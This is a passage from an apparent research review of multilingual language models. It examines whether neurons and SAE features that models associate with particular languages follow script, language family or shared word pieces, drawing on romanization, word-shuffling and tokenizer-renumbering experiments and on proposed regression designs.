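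Chinese and Japanese are a poor test of whether the groupings follow script or language family. Japanese combines Chinese characters with two scripts of its own, so the two share only part of their writing. Japanese also borrowed thousands of Chinese words along with the characters, so a shared character often represents a shared word.

Hindi and Urdu would be the most useful pair to compare. Linguists usually treat them as two standard forms of one language, with nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu a Perso-Arabic script. Marathi is more distantly related to Hindi but also uses Devanagari. Verma and colleagues' data could show whether Hindi shares more units with Urdu or with Marathi, but they don't report the figure for either pair.

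### The case for family

The best evidence that units can be shared across scripts comes from a 2024 study of a translation model, not a general language model. Tan and colleagues trained the model on 30 languages, six from each of five groups: Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Indo-Aryan and Afro-Asiatic. In each group, two languages had five million training sentences, two had one million and two had 100,000, except that Hausa had 334,000 instead of a million. The groups therefore had nearly equal amounts of training text, so differences in amount can't explain any clustering by group.

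In the first layer of the decoder, target languages from the same group tended to activate the same neurons, including Arabic and Hebrew, which have different alphabets. The decoder reads the translation produced so far, and Arabic and Hebrew have no word pieces in common apart from digits and punctuation. The shared neurons therefore can't all be responding to the same strings. Grammar is a more likely explanation. In both languages, for example, "and" and "the" are prefixes on the next word.

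Two of the other groups also mix scripts. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian use Cyrillic in this dataset, while Polish, Czech and Serbian use Latin letters. Tan and colleagues do not discuss Polish and Russian as a pair, so the only evidence for them is the general tendency of languages to cluster by group.

The Indo-Aryan group is more varied than its list of scripts suggests. The list gives Devanagari for Gujarati and Kannada, but each has its own script. Kannada is also Dravidian rather than Indo-Aryan. If it clusters with the five Indo-Aryan languages, common descent can't be the reason, though its many loanwords from Sanskrit could be.

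Maltese is an exception to grouping by family. It descends from a form of Arabic but uses Latin letters, and the model's neurons for Maltese overlap notably with those for the Romance languages. Tan and colleagues attribute this to borrowed vocabulary, much of which comes from Sicilian and Italian. Script alone would not explain why the Romance languages stand out, because the Germanic languages in the sample use Latin letters too.

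Stańczak and colleagues found in 2022 that languages of the same genus overlap more in the units they use for grammatical categories. They also found that overlap tends to rise with similarity in syntax, for every category except polarity (the marking of negation). The genus result supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence about script, because languages of one genus often share a script. All the Romance and Baltic languages in common use are written in Latin letters, for instance, so their greater overlap could partly reflect spelling.

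The appendix to that study has a matrix of overlaps for each of the 14 categories. If the matrices include Polish, Czech and Russian, as the selection rule suggests, readers could compare the Polish–Czech overlap with the Polish–Russian one. All three languages are Slavic, but only Polish and Czech share a script. A clearly lower overlap for Polish–Russian would suggest that script affects even units chosen for their grammatical information.

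Another comparison holds script constant and varies relatedness. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* used incomplete Indonesian sentences with answers in two languages. Amplifying the neurons for another language should shift the model toward the answer in that language, and the score is the share of sentences in which it does. Across three small models, the score was 100% in every model for Vietnamese neurons, between 92% and 100% for Turkish neurons, and 48%, 57% and 86% for Malay neurons.

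Indonesian, Vietnamese, Turkish and Malay all use Latin letters, so script can't explain why Malay is harder to steer towards. The paper attributes the low scores to the similarity of Indonesian and Malay. That is reasonable, because neurons that favoured neither language would be expected to score near 50%. The 86% comes from SeaLLMs-v3, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, which suggests that a model can develop units that separate even very close languages. Malay is closer to Indonesian than Vietnamese is in both descent and vocabulary, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two makes Malay harder to steer towards.

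### Similar languages without a common ancestor

The neurons that Tezuka and Inoue studied suggest that "family" may be the wrong word for what groups languages together. To find them, they averaged a layer's activations over many sentences to get a central point for each language. They got a central point for the shared region by also averaging in the English translations. They then measured how much each neuron, acting alone, moves an activation towards the relevant point:

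score = sim(*h* + *αv*, *C*) − sim(*h*, *C*)

Here *h* is the activation before the feed-forward layer adds its output, *α* is the neuron's value, *v* is its output vector, *C* is the central point, and sim is cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. For each language, Tezuka and Inoue kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest average scores. They looked for neurons that lead to the shared region in layers 1 to 20 and to the output language in layers 21 to 32.

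All the overlaps are far above chance. The lowest, 23% for Japanese and Dutch, means that their two sets of 1,000 neurons share about 374 (2,000 × *J* / (1 + *J*), where *J* is the Jaccard overlap). Most of the neurons that lead to the output language are in the last layer, which has 14,336 neurons. Even if all of them were there, two random sets of 1,000 would share only about 70.

Dutch and Italian have the highest overlap, which fits either explanation because both are Indo-European and both use Latin letters. Among neurons that lead to the output language, the overlap is 37% for Japanese and Korean but only 26% for Japanese and Italian. A shared script can't account for this difference, because Japanese uses a different script from both Korean and Italian.

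Tezuka and Inoue describe such results as specific to language families. But linguists have not established that Japanese and Korean are related. They do have similar grammar, with the verb at the end and particles after nouns, and many loanwords from Chinese. Shared units may therefore reflect similarity, whatever its origin, in which case related languages would share more of them because they are usually more alike.

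The selection rule suggests another explanation. It chooses neurons by the direction in which they push the activation, so two languages in the same direction from the shared region will have many neurons in common. Japanese and Korean both lie far from English in Llama-3-8B, which could result from their grammar or from other differences, such as the absence of Latin letters.

The paper also describes the overlap between similar languages as especially pronounced among neurons that lead to the output language. This is true in relative terms, since the Japanese–Korean overlap exceeds the Japanese–Italian overlap by about 42% for those neurons and by 24% for neurons that lead to the shared region. But the absolute differences are 11 and 10 percentage points, so the contrast between the two kinds of neuron is not large.

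### The same sentences in Latin letters

The most direct test of script compares the same language written in different scripts. Verma and colleagues took sentences from FLORES+, an extended version of the FLORES-200 translations, and converted them to Latin letters with the ICU Transliterator, a program that replaces characters according to fixed rules. They made one version with diacritics, such as the line in *ā*, and one without. They selected language-associated units separately for the original text and each romanized version, then compared the three sets. The words and their order are the same in each version, so a unit that represents Hindi regardless of script should appear in all three.

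Llama 3.2 1B uses mostly different units for a language's native script and its romanized form. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets is typically below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Spanish has a higher overlap, as expected, because it is already written in Latin letters. The romanized sets also share almost nothing with the English set. Verma and colleagues conclude that romanized text occupies a region separate from both English and the original script.

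Native and romanized text in the same language have an average Jaccard overlap of only about 25% in Llama-3-8B. That is low compared with the 51.7% overlap between Swedish and Danish, two different languages in the same script, in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Both figures come from LAPE at the 1% setting, although the samples of languages differ.

On the other hand, a Jaccard overlap makes the share of units that stay the same when the script changes look smaller than it is. If two sets are equally large and their Jaccard overlap is *J*, the share of each that also belongs to the other is 2*J* / (1 + *J*). An overlap of 0.25 therefore means that about 40% of the units stay the same. Verma and colleagues' term, "near-disjoint", seems too strong for that.

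They tested two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in case small models lack the capacity for units that work in both scripts. The separation persists in both but is weaker. The average overlap rises from about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, or from 20% of units shared to 40%. Two models that also differ in training are not enough to establish a trend, but the increase leaves open the possibility that much larger models have mostly script-independent units.

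A script can also produce apparent language groupings in a model that has learned little of the languages. For example, ParsBERT, which was trained on Persian, has many "Japanese" neurons.

### Units that survive the change of script

Verma and colleagues also asked what the surviving units represent. They used lang2vec, a database that describes languages by properties such as family membership, word order and the sounds they use. For each unit, they fitted a straight line to predict a property of a language from the unit's average activation in that language. They tested the predictions on languages they had left out of the fit. The score, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

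Units that belonged to both the native and the romanized set scored higher for family, syntax and sounds than units that belonged to only one. This held for both neurons and SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma-2-2B. The result suggests that both kinds of grouping exist in one model. Many units depend on the script, and a smaller group depends on properties that related languages share.

Verma and colleagues scored each unit by its best-predicted property of each type, so a unit had many chances to score well by luck, especially with few languages. But this applies equally to units that did not survive romanization. Surviving a perturbation also doesn't raise the score in general, since neurons that survived a shuffling of word order scored no higher than the rest.

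A high score for language family is also easier to interpret for some groups than for others. Russian and Bulgarian are the only Slavic languages in the romanization sample, and both use Cyrillic, so a unit could predict "Slavic" from Cyrillic letters alone. To predict "Indo-Aryan", a unit would have to respond similarly to Hindi, Marathi, Bengali and Urdu, which use three scripts between them. Separate scores for the two groups would make the result more convincing.

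### What else changes when Hindi is romanized

Romanizing Hindi changes its script, but it may also make the text unfamiliar to the model, because the conversion follows rules that few Hindi speakers use. The last words of the earlier Hindi sentence about politics, बात कर रहे हैं, become *bāta kara rahē haiṁ*, or *bata kara rahe haim* without diacritics. Someone typing Hindi in Latin letters would normally write *baat kar rahe hain*. Devanagari doesn't show that *bāt* and *kar* end without a vowel, so the program adds an *a* that speakers don't pronounce.

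Llama-3.1-8B can produce the ordinary spelling of romanized Hindi. An example of its output in *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov et al.) contains *samay* ("time") and *hain*, which would be *samaya* and *haiṁ* in the rule-based spelling. The model may have units for the romanized Hindi that people write online but not use them for text in the rule-based spelling.

Verma and colleagues tried to rule out unfamiliarity as an explanation by having the models translate both versions into English. The table gives BERTScores for five of the languages.

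| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Marathi | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The check works well for Russian. Both models translate romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic, but Verma and colleagues report that the two versions activate largely separate sets of units. The check is less convincing for Hindi, because romanizing the text lowers the score by 0.30 in Llama-3-8B. The models understand much of the romanized Hindi, but clearly not as well as the original.

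The scores for Urdu show how much the method of conversion matters. Hindi and Urdu would look very similar in ordinary Latin spelling, yet romanized Urdu's score in Llama-3-8B is less than half that of romanized Hindi. In their native scripts, their scores differ by only 0.04. Urdu spelling leaves out most short vowels, and a program that converts one character at a time can't restore them. A low overlap between native and romanized Urdu may therefore be due more to missing vowels than to the difference in script.

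For South Asian languages, Verma and colleagues also considered Dakshina, a dataset with more natural romanization. They treated it as supplementary because its sentences are not translations of one another.

Romanization also changes tokenization, which directly affects LAPE. Suppose a neuron fires once per word, on the last token. If Hindi in Devanagari has 1.5 tokens per word, the neuron fires on 67% of tokens. If romanized Hindi has 3 tokens per word, it fires on only 33%. With a threshold near 50%, it would count as a Hindi neuron in Devanagari but not in Latin letters, even though it responds to the same words.

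Verma and colleagues argue that tokenization is not the whole explanation, because the overlap stays low in the middle layers, long after the model has looked up the token vectors. The low overlap there shows that the difference persists, but not that script causes it. A text split into more pieces has more tokens at every layer, so tokenization still affects firing rates in deeper layers.

The two romanized versions are the strongest evidence that the units depend on more than script. Both use Latin letters and differ only in diacritics, so they would activate nearly the same units if units followed script alone. Instead, they activate largely different units, and the overlap between them is only slightly higher than the overlap of either with the native text. This result fits better with units that follow token pieces and familiar spellings, since a tokenizer treats *ā* and *a* as different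 characters.

The selection procedure may also lower the overlaps. Verma and colleagues selected units separately for each version of the text, and LAPE depends on the other languages in the sample. A neuron might fire on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script and on 3% of tokens in each of the ten other languages. Its LAPE score would be 1.40 in both versions. But in the native sample, neurons that respond to a distinctive script such as Korean or Bengali have very low scores and fill many of the available places. If the cutoff were 1.3 for native text and 1.5 for romanized text, the neuron would qualify only in the romanized version.

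A similar problem affects the comparison with English. In the native sample, a neuron that responds to all text in Latin letters fires only for English and Spanish. Its score is ln 2, or 0.69, so LAPE would probably select it. In the romanized sample, the same neuron fires for all eleven languages and has the highest possible score, ln 11, or 2.40, so LAPE would discard it. Romanized Hindi could therefore activate every neuron that responds to Latin letters and still have no overlap with English. This makes the near-zero figure weak evidence that the two use separate parts of the model.

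Spanish could show how large these effects are. Its text hardly changes under romanization, so any gap between its two sets comes mainly from the altered sample and, in one version, from the missing accents. Serbian would be a better test than Hindi for natural text in two scripts, because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters and converting one into the other is almost mechanical. Low overlap between the two forms would be much harder to attribute to strange spelling, though the tokens would still differ.

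These objections weaken the case for script but don't overturn it. Russian is still hard to explain by unfamiliarity, and no one has shown that tokenization or the choice of sample could account for the whole gap. Many language-associated units seem to depend on the written form of the text, which includes the script, the spelling and how the tokenizer divides it.

### Early, middle and late layers

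A model that answers a question in Hindi has to handle Devanagari when it reads the question and when it writes the answer, but the script matters less in between. Script could therefore shape the groupings mostly in the early and late layers, and language family mostly in the middle layers.

Tezuka and Inoue compared the activations of sentences with the same meaning in five languages. In Llama-3-8B, the languages form separate clusters in the first layers, move closer together towards the middle layers, and separate again in the last ones. Dutch and Italian stay close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never merge with it completely. The nearest neighbours of English sentences and their translations are also most similar in the middle layers, which suggests that the activations there depend more on meaning.

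Other studies found a similar pattern in the units themselves:

- In the neurons that Verma and colleagues studied in Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between native and romanized text peaks around layer 9 of 16, at about 0.3. SAE features show no such peak in that model, but they do in Gemma-2-2B.
- In the translation model of Tan and colleagues, the overlap between languages rises from layer to layer in the encoder and falls in the decoder. This happens for similar and dissimilar languages alike.

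In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov and colleagues also found that activations differ more by script towards the output. They trained a simple classifier at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish native-script from romanized versions of the same Hindi and Arabic sentences. Its accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the later ones, and the activations for the two versions became less similar with depth.

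The classifier's result for the early layers is surprising because Devanagari and Latin text enter the model as different tokens, so some difference must be present from the start. Consistent with this, Verma and colleagues found little overlap in the early layers. The classifier used activations averaged over the whole sentence, which may hide the difference. Both studies found that the two scripts are well separated near the output, but their disagreement about the early layers remains unexplained.

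Models also seem to go through an intermediate stage before producing the output script. Gurgurov and colleagues had models convert Malayalam words into five other scripts, including Devanagari, Arabic and Cyrillic. They read predictions from earlier layers with the logit lens, which works like the method used on Sarvam-1 but without the trained transformation. In some of the last ten layers, the predicted token was often part of the word in Latin letters, even though neither the input nor the correct output contained any. This suggests that the models can represent a word's sounds separately from the script they will use. However, the task explicitly asks for a change of script, so ordinary Hindi text might not produce the same effect.

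The attention heads that determine the script do not seem to group languages by script or family. Gurgurov and colleagues tested the heads found on Hindi and Arabic with ten questions in each of five other languages: Marathi, Urdu, Russian, Greek and Japanese. Marathi shares its script with Hindi, while Urdu is very close to Hindi but shares most of its script with Arabic. Greek and Japanese share a script with neither. Since the heads worked in most of these languages, they probably determine only whether the output is in Latin or another script. The specific script must then depend on other information, such as the language of the prompt.

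A steering experiment gave a similar result. Gurgurov and colleagues averaged the difference between native-script and romanized activations over Hindi and Arabic, then added it to the activations of other languages. In one direction, this changed most other scripts to Latin. In the other, Polish output sometimes drifted towards Cyrillic, French towards Arabic script and Indonesian towards Thai. Polish has close relatives written in Cyrillic, but French is unrelated to Arabic and Indonesian to Thai, so language family does not explain which script the model switched to.

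These results fit a simple account. Units in the first layers respond to characters and word pieces, so languages with the same script share many of them. Units in the middle layers respond more to grammar and meaning, so related languages can share them even when their scripts differ. In the last layers, the model has to produce particular words in a particular script, so both script and language family matter. If this account is right, Hindi should share more units with Marathi than with Urdu in the first layers, and more with Urdu than with Marathi in the middle layers.

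Some evidence is harder to fit in. Verma and colleagues could predict language family from SAE features even in early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but could predict a language's sounds mainly in the deepest layers. The early features might indicate family because related languages can share a script, as Russian and Bulgarian share Cyrillic. Tan and colleagues' family clusters also appear in the first decoder layer, but by then the decoder has access to the encoder's full representation of the sentence.

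Tezuka and Inoue note that language-specific neurons lie mostly in the first and last few layers, where the written form should matter most. LAPE discards units that are active in all languages, including many middle-layer units that respond to meaning. Studies that use LAPE are therefore likely to find more dependence on script than exists in the model as a whole.

This may explain why two results from 2026 appear to conflict. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a study by Karne in which the same sentence in different scripts activates substantially overlapping SAE features, while Verma and colleagues found little overlap. If Karne counted all active features, most of them could represent the sentence's topic and meaning, which don't change with the script. Verma and colleagues counted only features associated with particular languages, which are the ones most likely to depend on the script.

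## How much of the sharing comes from shared words and word pieces?

Shared words and word pieces probably account for part of the overlap between related languages, but nobody has measured how large that part is. When two languages have no word pieces in common, a model is much worse at applying what it learned in one language to the other. That result comes from test scores, not counts of shared units. Arabic and Hebrew have hardly any word pieces in common but still activate similar neurons in a translation model, so identical pieces can't be the only cause.

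### What an identical word piece does

The Spanish sentence *Hace mucho tiempo que habla de política* and its Portuguese translation *Há muito tempo que fala de política* have seven words each. Three of them, *que*, *de* and *política*, are identical. If the tokenizer keeps these words whole, the model starts from the same vector for each one in both languages. The other words may also share some pieces, depending on where the tokenizer splits them.

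In the first layer, attention adds information from earlier words before the feed-forward layer does its work. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the feed-forward layer receives *e* + *a*, where *e* is the token's own vector and *a* is what attention has added. A neuron that looks for the pattern *w* measures

*w* · (*e* + *a*) = *w* · *e* + *w* · *a*

The first term is the same in Spanish and Portuguese, so the neuron can respond differently only if the second term differs. For *que*, attention can draw on *Hace mucho tiempo* in Spanish and *Há muito tempo* in Portuguese. The first word of a text has no earlier words for attention to draw on. If a Spanish and a Portuguese text both begin with *De*, every unit in a model that reads from left to right has the same value at that word, in every layer.

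A shared vector can still have an effect in later layers, which draw on more context. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained small 12-layer models on Dutch and English text and varied which words had a single vocabulary entry for both languages. Their word lists contained 2,806 words with the same meaning in both, such as *winter*, and 511 false friends, such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. Even in the last layer, a false friend's vectors in Dutch and English sentences were more alike if the word had one entry than if it had two.

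Words with a single entry, including false friends, were also easier for the models to predict than comparable words that exist in only one of the languages. Škrjanec and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to frequency, since a shared entry is trained on text from both languages. They measured predictions and vectors and did not look at individual neurons.

Sharing can also arise at the model's output, because the model chooses the next token from the same vocabulary in every language. For example, a neuron in the last layers that raises the score of *que* is useful in both Spanish and Portuguese.

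Many of the neurons that LAPE lists for both Spanish and Portuguese probably respond to more than identical words. In the example, a neuron that fired only on the three shared words and the full stop would be active on four of eight tokens, or 50%, just under the reported thresholds of 51.5% and 55.4%. It would also fire on *de* and *que* in French and Catalan, which would raise its entropy. However, this is only one sentence, and a tokenizer that cuts words into shorter pieces would create more matches. Identical words could more easily account for shared SAE features, because the rule of Andrylie and colleagues requires activity on only about 10% of tokens, which a few common function words could supply.

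Whole words are a crude measure of what two languages have in common. The Czech and Slovak versions of the sentence share two of their five words, *O* and *už*. That is a slightly lower proportion than for Spanish and Portuguese, even though Czech and Slovak are closer to each other. The Hindi and Nepali versions share no words, because Nepali attaches endings to *samay* and *rājnīti*. A tokenizer that separated those endings would produce pieces that the two versions share.

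### Borrowed words in Maltese

Related languages usually have similar vocabularies because they inherited the same words. Borrowing weakens this link between ancestry and vocabulary, as in Maltese, which is related to Arabic and Hebrew but has many Romance loanwords. Maltese is the exception to grouping by family in the translation model of Tan and colleagues, where its neurons overlap notably with those of the Romance languages. If inherited grammar determined the groupings, Maltese would share neurons mainly with Arabic and Hebrew.

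Maltese loanwords from Sicilian and Italian include *familja* ("family") and *skola* ("school"). All 30 languages used one list of 128,000 word pieces, so Maltese and Italian could easily share pieces. Tan and colleagues attribute the sharing to borrowing but did not test this.

Their way of recording activity may exaggerate the effect of loanwords. A neuron counts as active in a sentence if it fires on any token, so a single loanword like *skola* can make a neuron count even if it fires on no other Maltese word. A better test would record neurons separately at words of Italian origin and at words of Semitic origin, such as *dar* ("house"). If the overlap with Italian appeared only at the borrowed words, vocabulary would be the likely cause. If it also appeared at *dar*, the model would seem to group the whole language with Romance, perhaps because the Maltese text it was trained on contained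 so many Romance words.

Haitian Creole, which overlaps with French in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, may be a second case. It spells words as they sound, so French *l'école* ("the school") has become *lekòl* ("school"). The two languages therefore have fewer identical word pieces than their shared vocabulary would suggest. A small amount of training text could also partly explain the overlap. Basque, which has Spanish loanwords, would be another useful comparison if someone published overlaps for it.

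### Shuffled sentences

Verma and colleagues tested whether language-associated units depend on grammar. They shuffled the words in each sentence, selected the units again, and compared the new sets with the original ones. Shuffling destroys most of the syntax but leaves the words, their frequencies and the script unchanged. The new sets should therefore lose units that depend on word order and keep those that respond to words or characters.

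Most of the units stayed the same. In Llama 3.2 1B, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Korean, and for languages written in Cyrillic. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.7 means that they share about 82% of their units. After romanization, the overlap in the same model was typically below 0.3, or less than about 46% of units shared. Neurons were fairly stable in every language, but SAE features were less stable in several languages that use the Latin script.

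The neurons that still qualified when word order was shuffled were also more important. When Verma and colleagues set these Hindi neurons to zero, perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.79 times its normal level. Zeroing the neurons that qualified only with normal word order raised it to 1.08 times, hardly more than the 1.06 times for one of the random comparison sets.

This result counts against the idea that most language-associated units depend on word order. It fits the idea that they respond to vocabulary, but it fits other explanations too. Shuffling moves whole words, so the endings that mark case, number and tense remain, and a unit that detects Slavic case endings could still respond. So could a unit that tracks which language the text is in, because a shuffled Czech sentence is still Czech. Shuffling changes neither the words nor the script, so it can't separate their effects.

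Shared vocabulary may explain why SAE features are less stable in Latin-script languages. A Thai token nearly always identifies the language on its own, whereas *de* could be Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan or French. To tell such languages apart, a feature has to use neighbouring words, and shuffling changes those neighbours. Verma and colleagues similarly suggest that these features are sensitive to local patterns in the text. If this is right, features for Spanish and Portuguese should be particularly unstable under shuffling, and those for Czech and Slovak even more so.

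### Training with and without shared word pieces

Researchers disputed the role of shared word pieces long before they compared neurons across languages. The usual test was zero-shot transfer, in which a model learns a task from examples in one language and then has to do it in another. Two early studies, by Pires, Schlinger and Garrette in 2019 and by K, Wang, Mayhew and Roth in 2020, examined m-BERT and models built like it. K and colleagues trained models on two languages and found that removing the overlap in word pieces made very little difference to transfer.

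Later summaries differ on what the 2019 study found. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, cite it as evidence that overlap brings moderate gains. A review, *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023), lists it among the studies that do not support a positive correlation between overlap and transfer. The review also notes that some of the correlational evidence is weakened because languages that shared little vocabulary also tended to differ in word order.

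Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) note in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* that words appearing in both languages' test sets can also inflate transfer scores. A model might then score well by recognising a few familiar words, which makes the scores less reliable as evidence of what happens inside it.

Kallini and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled experiment so far. They trained 24 models, each with 85 million parameters (not counting the vocabulary), on English and one of six other languages. For each pair, they cut the text into pieces once with the XLM-R tokenizer and then changed only the numbering. If the tokenizer has *N* pieces, piece *x* keeps its number in English and becomes *x* + *N* in the other language, so the model treats it as two unrelated pieces. The text, the places where the tokenizer cuts it and the frequency of each piece in each language stay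 the same.

This let Kallini and colleagues choose which pieces the languages shared. For each pair, one model kept all the shared pieces and another kept none. A third kept only the pieces whose meanings were most similar in the two languages, and a fourth kept only those whose meanings were least similar. To rank the pieces by similarity of meaning, they collected 100 examples of each piece in each language and compared the average vectors that XLM-R produced for them.

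The models then learned, from English examples alone, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The table shows their accuracy in the other language.

| Second language | All pieces shared | Only similar meanings | Only different meanings | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.59% | 73.99% | 74.55% | 42.67% |
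| German | 69.44% | 69.98% | 69.30% | 35.01% |
| Turkish | 49.46% | 56.11% | 52.32% | 37.82% |
| Chinese | 63.29% | 60.42% | 55.87% | 36.35% |
| Arabic | 61.32% | 61.14% | 49.40% | 32.93% |
| Swahili | 48.24% | 49.26% | 43.49% | 33.75% |

Kallini and colleagues found that without shared word pieces, accuracy falls close to guessing in most of the languages, a much larger effect than K and colleagues reported. Kallini and colleagues used models that predict the next token, while K and colleagues used models that fill in missing words, but it isn't clear that this explains the difference.

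When only pieces with similar meanings were shared, they made up about 18% of the Spanish test text, yet the model did almost as well as with full overlap. It must also have applied what it learned in English to the other 82%, where every piece had its own entry. The shared pieces seem to act as anchors that bring the two languages' representations together during training, which also helps with words that have no spelling in common.

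A shared unit could form because Spanish and Portuguese have *política* and thousands of other words in common, and later respond just as well to differently spelled equivalents such as *habla* and *fala*. Anyone who examined the finished model would conclude that the unit represents meaning or grammar. That would correctly describe what the unit responds to, but the unit might never have formed without the shared vocabulary.

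Meaning matters more for some languages than for others. In Arabic, accuracy was almost 12 points higher when the shared pieces had similar meanings than when they had different meanings, although the shares of the test text they made up differed much less (10.4% and 7.5%). In Spanish and German, the two settings gave nearly equal results. Sharing more pieces isn't always better. Among the settings with overlap, Turkish did worst when it shared every piece with English.

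In a middle layer of the models without shared pieces, pieces with similar meanings in the two languages still had more similar vectors than pieces with different meanings, although the gap was smaller than in the models with full overlap. Some alignment therefore develops from how words are used, even when the languages have no pieces in common.

All six pairs include English, so none is as close as Spanish and Portuguese or Czech and Slovak. The results don't clearly show that closely related languages need shared pieces less, although their similar grammar could give the model another way to align them. Without shared pieces, Spanish had the highest accuracy, but German, which is more closely related to English than Spanish is, scored below Turkish and Chinese.

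Kallini and colleagues compared vectors and task scores but did not count shared units. Their models would be well suited to such a count, though LAPE is unsuitable for a model with only two languages because it ranks last the neurons that serve both. One could instead check whether the same neurons respond to a sentence and its translation. If that agreement fell to chance in the models without shared pieces, shared pieces would be necessary for neurons to become shared in models of this kind.

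Some evidence from neurons suggests that larger multilingual models don't need shared words or word pieces to use the same units across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank looked for neurons that respond to 200 concepts, such as "house" or "earthquake", in translated sentences. They found that in BLOOM-560M, the smallest BLOOM model, two languages share on average about a sixth of the 500 neurons that best indicate a concept. Random sets would share less than 1%. More than half of the language pairs use different scripts. If those pairs had no neurons in common, the same-script pairs would have to share nearly 40% to produce the same average. That is possible but seems unlikely, because many of the same-script pairs are as unrelated as Vietnamese and Zulu.

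### Separating the causes statistically

With overlap figures for enough pairs of languages, a regression could estimate how much each factor contributes. For languages *i* and *j*, a simple version would be

overlap = β₀ + β₁ · family + β₂ · script + β₃ · tokens + β₄ · data + *u*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ + error

where "family" measures how distantly the languages are related, "script" is 1 if they use the same script and 0 if not, "tokens" is their token overlap, and "data" is the amount of training text, for instance in the smaller of the two languages. Each β estimates how the overlap in units changes when that factor changes and the others stay the same. The terms *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ allow for languages that have unusually high or low overlap with all others.

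Token overlap is partly a consequence of family and script, because languages with a common ancestor inherit similar words, and those words become shared tokens if the languages also use the same script. If the regression includes "tokens", β₁ measures only the part of family's effect that does not pass through shared tokens, whereas without "tokens" it measures the whole effect. A researcher could therefore truthfully report a small effect of family with "tokens" included and a large one without it, from the same data.

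Closely correlated factors also make the estimates imprecise. If the other factors predict 90% of the variation in token overlap, the standard error of β₃ is

1 / √(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.2

times as large as it would be if they predicted none. The regression might then show that the factors matter together and still be unable to say which one does.

Token overlap can be high even between languages with different alphabets. Kallini and colleagues report that English and Arabic share 70% of the distinct pieces that occur in either text, and English and Spanish 88%. A large web collection in one language contains many stray words from the other, and each piece counts equally, however rare it is. A more meaningful measure takes each piece's share of the text in each language and adds up the smaller of the two shares over all pieces. In the Spanish and Portuguese example, this gives 50% if each word is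 one piece and the full stop is counted too.

The 21 languages in the study by Gurgurov and colleagues form 210 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each language appears in 20 pairs and anything peculiar to it affects all of them. For example, Tibetan has 1,492 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Spanish has 298, so their Jaccard overlap could not exceed 298 / 1,492, or 20%, even if every Spanish neuron were also a Tibetan one. Similar ceilings apply to Tibetan's other pairs. Swedish and Danish also share most of their neurons, so the overlap between Danish and Dutch adds little to what we know from the overlap between Swedish and Dutch. An ordinary regression assumes the pairs are independent, so it would greatly understate the uncertainty.

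The terms for individual languages deal with part of this problem. Another safeguard is to shuffle the language names many times, keeping the table of overlaps intact, and count how often the shuffled data produce an effect as strong as the real one. A third is to leave out each language in turn, with all its pairs, and test whether the regression can predict those pairs.

No published study appears to have fitted such a regression to counts of shared units. Stańczak and colleagues related overlap to genus, syntax and the amount of training text, but tested each separately. Their 666 comparisons for grammatical number also come from only 37 languages.

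The closest attempt to answer this is by Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. In four models, they looked for a direction in the activations that controls a grammatical choice in one language, such as between "is" and "are", and tested whether changing it has the same effect in another language. In a regression with terms for each model and for both languages, this effect was weaker when the two languages differed more in syntax, for all three grammatical constructions they studied.

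The regression did not include script, family or token overlap, so syntactic distance may be a proxy for any of them. Boguraev and colleagues found that syntactic distance was significantly correlated with token overlap, the proportion of related words and a second measure of grammatical similarity, and they write that they had too little data to estimate separate effects. But they also found effects above their control conditions between languages with different scripts, which token overlap alone would not explain.

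*Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) instead predicted transfer scores from descriptions of the languages, and tested its predictions by leaving out one language at a time. A model using a full set of these descriptions explained 49% of the variation in the scores. Overlap in word pieces explained about 4%, and overlap in whole words 1%. Script correlated with transfer more strongly than any other single factor. Comparing vocabulary overlap with the full set is somewhat unfair to vocabulary, because it sets one number against many features, and the word pieces came from separate tokenizers for each language, not from the model's own. Transfer scores also do not necessarily follow the same pattern as shared units.

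The regression needs pairs of languages that differ in only one factor. More pairs of the usual kind would not help much, because most related languages that share a script also share vocabulary. Hindi and Urdu come close to differing only in script, at least in everyday vocabulary. Maltese and Arabic are also related, but they differ in both script and much of their vocabulary.

No pair of natural languages differs only in vocabulary, but renumbering the word pieces can create such a case. If one model were trained on Czech and Slovak with shared pieces, and another on the same text with separate numbers for each language's pieces, the languages would differ between the two models only in token overlap. A model receives the numbers of the pieces, not their letters, so renumbering removes the effect of a shared script along with that of shared words. To separate the two effects, one could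 restore the common numbers only for single letters and short pieces that carry no meaning, and measure how much of the sharing returns.

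## Does a shared unit do the same work in each language?

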